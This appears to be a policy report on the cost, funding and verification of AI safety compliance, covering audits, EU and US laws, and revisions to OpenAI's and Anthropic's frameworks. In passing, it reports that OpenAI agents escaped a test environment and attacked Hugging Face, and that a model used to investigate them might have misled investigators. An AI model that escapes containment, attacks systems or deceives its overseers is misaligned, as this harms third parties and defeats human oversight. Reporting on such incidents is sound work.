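If the cheap test costs 5% as much as the full one and 30% of models go on to the full test, the average cost per model falls by 65%. For severe risks, models that pass the cheap test should still take the full one. For lesser risks, testers should also give the full test to a few randomly chosen models that passed the cheap one, to learn how often it misses something.

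### Automating compliance

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that AI rules will become cheaper to follow as AI gets better at compliance work. Much of that work is done on a computer, including running evaluations, drafting reports, tracking changes in the law and answering regulators.

The paper then proposes that lawmakers pass a rule now but have it start only once automation has made compliance cheap enough. It calls this condition an "automatability trigger". Its example is a law against exporting certain models without permission if they would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that:

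- identifies which models the law covers, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that people can easily review.

These numbers are placeholders. The idea is appealing because it limits the cost for every firm, whereas a size threshold only makes sure that rich firms pay. It could also encourage companies to build compliance tools, since they would know there would be a future market for them.

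The paper acknowledges that dangerous models may arrive before cheap compliance tools do, which is the most serious objection. It also accepts that officials would find the savings hard to measure and that firms might mislead the tool. Some costs would remain regardless, because automation can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release, guard a data centre, or replace human testers where a rule requires them.

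The error limits would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an official would need to test it on about 300 known dangerous models without a miss. That many examples probably don't exist. False alarms are another problem when dangerous models are rare. If 5 models in 1,000 were dangerous, a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 safe ones.

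Another weakness is that the developers best placed to build the tool would have an incentive not to, because the law could not take effect without it. Lawmakers could fix this by setting a final date on which the law takes effect regardless, as the Commission first proposed for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Automation saved time in one recent investigation but did not make it cheap or fully reliable. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes how METR used an OpenAI model to examine about 1,200 OpenAI agents after some had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The model read more than 70,000 messages in six days, using about $400,000 of computing credits. One expert spending two minutes on each message would have needed about 290 working days, which would cost $875,000 at $3,000 a day. But the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, because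 a version of it took part in the incident.

### Relief for small firms

The simplest way to lower the cost is to exempt firms below a certain size. This costs the government almost nothing and saves exempt firms the whole expense. When companies outgrew the audit exemption under Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000.

Thresholds fail when small firms create large risks, and they go out of date. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 10^26 operations of training cost roughly $100 million in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms will reach that threshold. Newer "reasoning" models have also weakened the link between training computation and ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could adjust for cheaper computing but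 not for dangerous models that use less training computation.

Lower fees help only firms that owe a fee, so they would not help the CV-screening start-up, which can assess itself. They also move the cost to the assessor, such as a certifier of medical devices, unless the government makes up the difference.

Publicly funded testing avoids both problems. A government can direct it at the riskiest products rather than the smallest firms, though testing may stop when the budget runs out. A government could also pay for small firms to use an approved testing tool. Paying per test would make spending easier to control than an open-ended promise to cover firms' compliance costs.

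Government testing doesn't guarantee openness. MLex (2026) reports that the Trump administration faced criticism in September for withholding the details of a voluntary assessment scheme it had promised in June. If a public body publishes neither its methods nor its results, other testers have little to reuse.

### Levies, insurance and purchasing rules

A levy on large developers can pay for testing without using taxes. A 0.1% charge on Anthropic's research computing would raise about $12 million a year at its rate of spending in early 2026, enough for about 20 basic audits at $600,000 each.

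Existing proposals are much more modest. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of running their registration scheme. A levy can make a regulator depend on the companies it supervises, especially if they can bargain over the amount each year. Fixing the rate in law would reduce that risk.

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly payment. An insurer could require an audit or charge less to developers that pass one. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A fair premium would be about $1 million a year before the insurer's own costs. An audit that halves the risk would cut the premium by $500,000, which would cover most of the cost of a $600,000 audit.

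Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators can owe after an accident. AI developers would get a similar limit if a federal body certified their safety practices. This would give them a reason to accept certification without making it compulsory.

Limiting a developer's liability shifts any damage costs above the limit to others. If an accident causes $10 billion in damage and the developer owes at most $1 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $9 billion. The developer then has less reason to prevent the accident, so the certifier's requirements would have to make up for the weaker incentive. Insurers also have few past AI disasters on which to base premiums.

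Purchasing rules that require an assessment move the cost to buyers, because sellers will try to recover the expense in their prices. These rules work only if the buyer is powerful, and they may exclude small suppliers unless the buyer accepts assessments those suppliers already have. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep their own purchasing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so states could still ask for evidence when buying AI even if Congress overrode their audit laws.

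A legislature can also offer legal protection to developers who undergo an assessment. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence. The early version would have given developers more reason to pay for certification, but it would have moved part of the burden to people harmed by a certified model.

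### Who should pay the auditor

Most proposals let developers choose and pay their auditors. This keeps the expense off taxpayers but gives auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor that earns $600,000 a year from a client, and hopes to keep that client for five more years, risks losing $3 million by reporting a serious failure.

The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both forbid paying auditors based on the result of the audit. The ban helps, but a developer unhappy with the result can still hire another auditor the following year. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. Independent people may be hard to find, since many experts own shares in frontier AI companies.

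Free help can create a similar conflict. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents. An investigator that needs the subject's help to afford its work is in a weak position if the subject refuses to provide it, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI.

Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But a column in The Korea Times (2026) points out that the state has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. California does not require audits, but it goes further in overseeing auditors. By January 2028 the state must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and, according to CalMatters, bars them from seeking a job with a company during its audit.

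The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to have a federal licence. To get one, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

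Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competition between verifiers will improve their methods. But they might compete by being lenient, because developers choose among them. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct, so the main penalty would be losing their licence. Without some protection, though, a single disaster could bankrupt a verifier, so few organisations might take the work.

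A government could remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. Companies would still bear the cost, but a verifier would no longer need to please the company it examines. Officials would have to set fair fees and find verifiers with the right skills, which would add to the cost of running the scheme.

### Three remedies compared

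The figures in this example are invented. Five large firms and 15 small ones sell similar AI products. Each must pay €400,000 for an assessment, so the total is €8 million.

| Remedy | Total cost | Who pays | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8 million | All 20 firms, €400,000 each | Nothing |
| Exempt the small firms | €2 million | The 5 large firms, €400,000 each | The 15 small firms' products |
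| Share an assessment that halves the cost | €4 million | All 20 firms, €200,000 each | Nothing, if each firm still tests what is particular to its product |
| Subsidise half the cost | €8 million | All 20 firms, €200,000 each; taxpayers, €4 million | Nothing |

Sharing the work saves each firm as much as the subsidy does, but only sharing reduces the total cost. Sharing works only if the firms' products have enough in common, such as the same underlying model. For each firm's cost to halve, about €210,000 of its work must be identical to the others', so that the 20 firms can do that work once and split the bill.

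The exemption saves €6 million by leaving 15 products untested, which is worthwhile only if testing would prevent less than €400,000 of expected harm per product. If the firms can share an assessment, testing a small firm's product costs only €200,000, and the case for exempting it weakens. A regulator should therefore look for ways to make the assessment cheaper before deciding whom to exempt.

The remedies can also be combined. After sharing, the small firms would owe €3 million in total. Taxpayers could pay this, or the government could collect it from the large firms. If the large firms paid, each would owe €800,000, twice as much as with no remedy, and would have good reason to object.

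## Checking whether a standard has been adopted

A company can sign a standard and ignore it, or follow it only until it becomes a burden. The questions below are ordered from easiest to hardest to answer, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does the standard cover the company? | Training computation, revenue, what the product does, suppliers' customer lists | Counting exempt companies as violators |
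| Has the company declared that it complies? | A signature, certificate, public notice or published framework | Treating a promise as the work itself |
| Has it done the required work? | Dated test results, logs, an audit with access to both | Treating a well-written document as proof |
| Did the work change a decision? | A delayed release, a redesigned product, a safeguard added after a test | Assuming a test mattered because it came before the release |
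| Does compliance last when it becomes expensive? | Repeated checks, old versions of the company's rules, its conduct under pressure | Judging by a year in which compliance cost little |

A company that never changes a release decision after testing may have had good test results. Its claim to have adopted the standard is more convincing if it wrote down beforehand which result would have stopped the release. Repeated checks matter because compliance can lapse, as it did at most of the payment card firms that had passed an earlier assessment.

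### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that they must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500. The law took effect in July 2023.

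The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category:

*Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most successful group*

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

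For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these disclosures. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, so the missing disclosures don't show that they broke it. The 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did.

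*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so nobody outside the companies knows how many employers it covers. An employer can claim that its recruiters make the real decision, just as companies might add a human step to avoid the EU's AI Act. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them.

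The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city agency had found one. The 17 are unproven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the gap between the two counts shows that the agency's own count was a poor measure of compliance.

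The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's press release (reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The students had much the same problem. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and kept incomplete records. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

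If the city catches one potential violation in 17, the expected cost of a first $500 penalty is about $29, though repeated violations cost more. The city could catch more violations by making every large employer sign a yearly statement on whether it uses such a tool, then comparing the statements with the customer lists of companies that sell the tools.

A published audit leaves questions about how it was done. The city's rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The published summary lists the ratios but not what the employer did about them. Comparing one employer's summaries over several years would help show whether the employer responded, especially if the employer also had to report changes to the tool.

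### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

It is much easier to tell which frontier developers are covered, because only a few companies train such large models. Most of them have also said they will follow the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

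Google signed the EU's code of practice but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

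Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The cost of safety testing explains little of this, since xAI accepted the chapter that requires evaluations, outside testers and incident reports. The copyright chapter could also be expensive, by limiting what a company can train on. Meta gave legal reasons, although a company that expects unclear duties may also expect them to be costly.

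Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

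Some requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. At least some of these went to developers of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

These requests are for evidence that the work was done, which a signature does not provide. They are not findings of wrongdoing. The office has limited capacity, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

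### SaferAI's scores for 12 safety frameworks

SaferAI has also examined what developers promise in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

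Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot without developing new practices. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had promised in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, as an ideal that young companies would not yet meet. They also gave less credit for saying that a company "may" do something than for saying that it "will". Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires.

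The ranking also depends on the weights. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance each count for a quarter of the total. Without governance, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 29%, and the Emirati company G42 would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework, although readers can check each score against the published reasons for it.

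Scoring only the frameworks also affected SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had made more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's rating alone is therefore not enough to judge what a company does.

Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company whose practice fell short of its promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Its draft framework also set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyber capabilities when it came out in July 2025. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, published the following month.

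### OpenAI's clause on rivals

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this only if OpenAI first confirms that the rival has released such a system, then judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

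OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that an unsafe rival raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That reason concerns competition and the benefit of safeguards, not their cost, though a company that loses customers to a less careful rival would also have a commercial reason to use the clause.

Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the update, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its own standards, since they must stay stricter than those of the rival it cites. But that rival could be the least careful company in the industry, and several companies could each decide that relaxing their own standards slightly adds no meaningful risk. Outsiders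 can at least see when OpenAI uses the clause, if it keeps its promise to announce the change.

### Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under the original policy, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, which carry different weight:

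- *Cost.* Anthropic had put its current higher level of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", so the existing bill was not the problem. It feared that later levels might be impossible for one company to reach. The strictest security standard it cited was "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND.
- *Technical doubt.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the results.
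- *Competition.* If one developer paused while careless ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.
- *Politics.* Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic described an "anti-regulatory political climate".

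Competition best explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Doubt about the tests is a reason to rewrite the thresholds, but when Anthropic was unsure in the past, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It adds that the situation Anthropic fears has not yet arisen, so the company withdrew the promise before keeping it became expensive.

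The policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on rivals' progress and safeguards. For highly capable models, Anthropic will delay if it clearly leads the field and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when delay would lose it the most business. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

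Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the revision, arguing that people should judge changes on their merits and that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but not hard to change any policy at all. Both points can be right, because even a sensible revision gives outsiders less reason to rely on the next promise, particularly if the original promise was meant to hold when competitors did not cooperate.

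Other parts of the new policy are easier to check than before. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and some reports need an outside review. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. When SaferAI assessed 12 companies, including Anthropic under its older policy, none had promised not to interfere with outside findings. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safe.

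### Reading a series of revisions

A company can have several motives for one revision, so a longer record of revisions is more useful. The table lists the companies' stated reasons and the type each reason most resembles.

| Change | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: a full assessment after six months of improvements to a model, not three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing | Cost in staff time |
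| OpenAI, April 2025: weaker safeguards possible if a rival is careless | The rival has already raised the overall risk | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Technical judgement |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no unconditional pause | Rivals would continue | Mainly competition |
| Anthropic, July 2026: at least 200 employees see the full risk report, instead of all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive to share widely | Confidentiality |

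The May 2025 change deserves scrutiny because it narrowed the security standard in the same month Anthropic began applying it. Anthropic's technical argument for the change may be correct, but the narrower requirement also saves work, and an outsider can't separate the two motives without internal records. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of every change with the reason for it, and Anthropic does this.

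A reader also needs to know which document has legal force. OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under California law and the EU Code, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. A regulator may find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document, and the company can probably drop that promise without changing its legal commitments.

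### OpenAI's Astra pause

In August 2026 OpenAI faced an expensive test of its framework, which required it to halt further development of any model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it paused internal work on a model called Astra, which it thought might be that capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August both the Astra work and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold.

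OpenAI also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then, the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release (Financial Express, *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*).

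OpenAI stopped work before it had formally decided that Astra was over the threshold, which is good evidence that a safety rule can change a decision. It is weaker evidence that the rule alone was responsible, because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment, and this gave the company strong reasons to tighten security even without a framework. The account of what was paused also comes mainly from OpenAI.

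The new precautions are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. For a developer with Anthropic's research computing bill, a 20% overhead on all of that computing would cost about $1.2 billion over six months. The monitoring would be an obvious thing to cut for a developer under pressure to release its next model.

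OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month because its models were approaching thresholds it had first set in 2023. Those thresholds may well have needed updating. A reader can check whether the revision weakens them by applying both versions to Astra and seeing whether the new one would still have required a halt.
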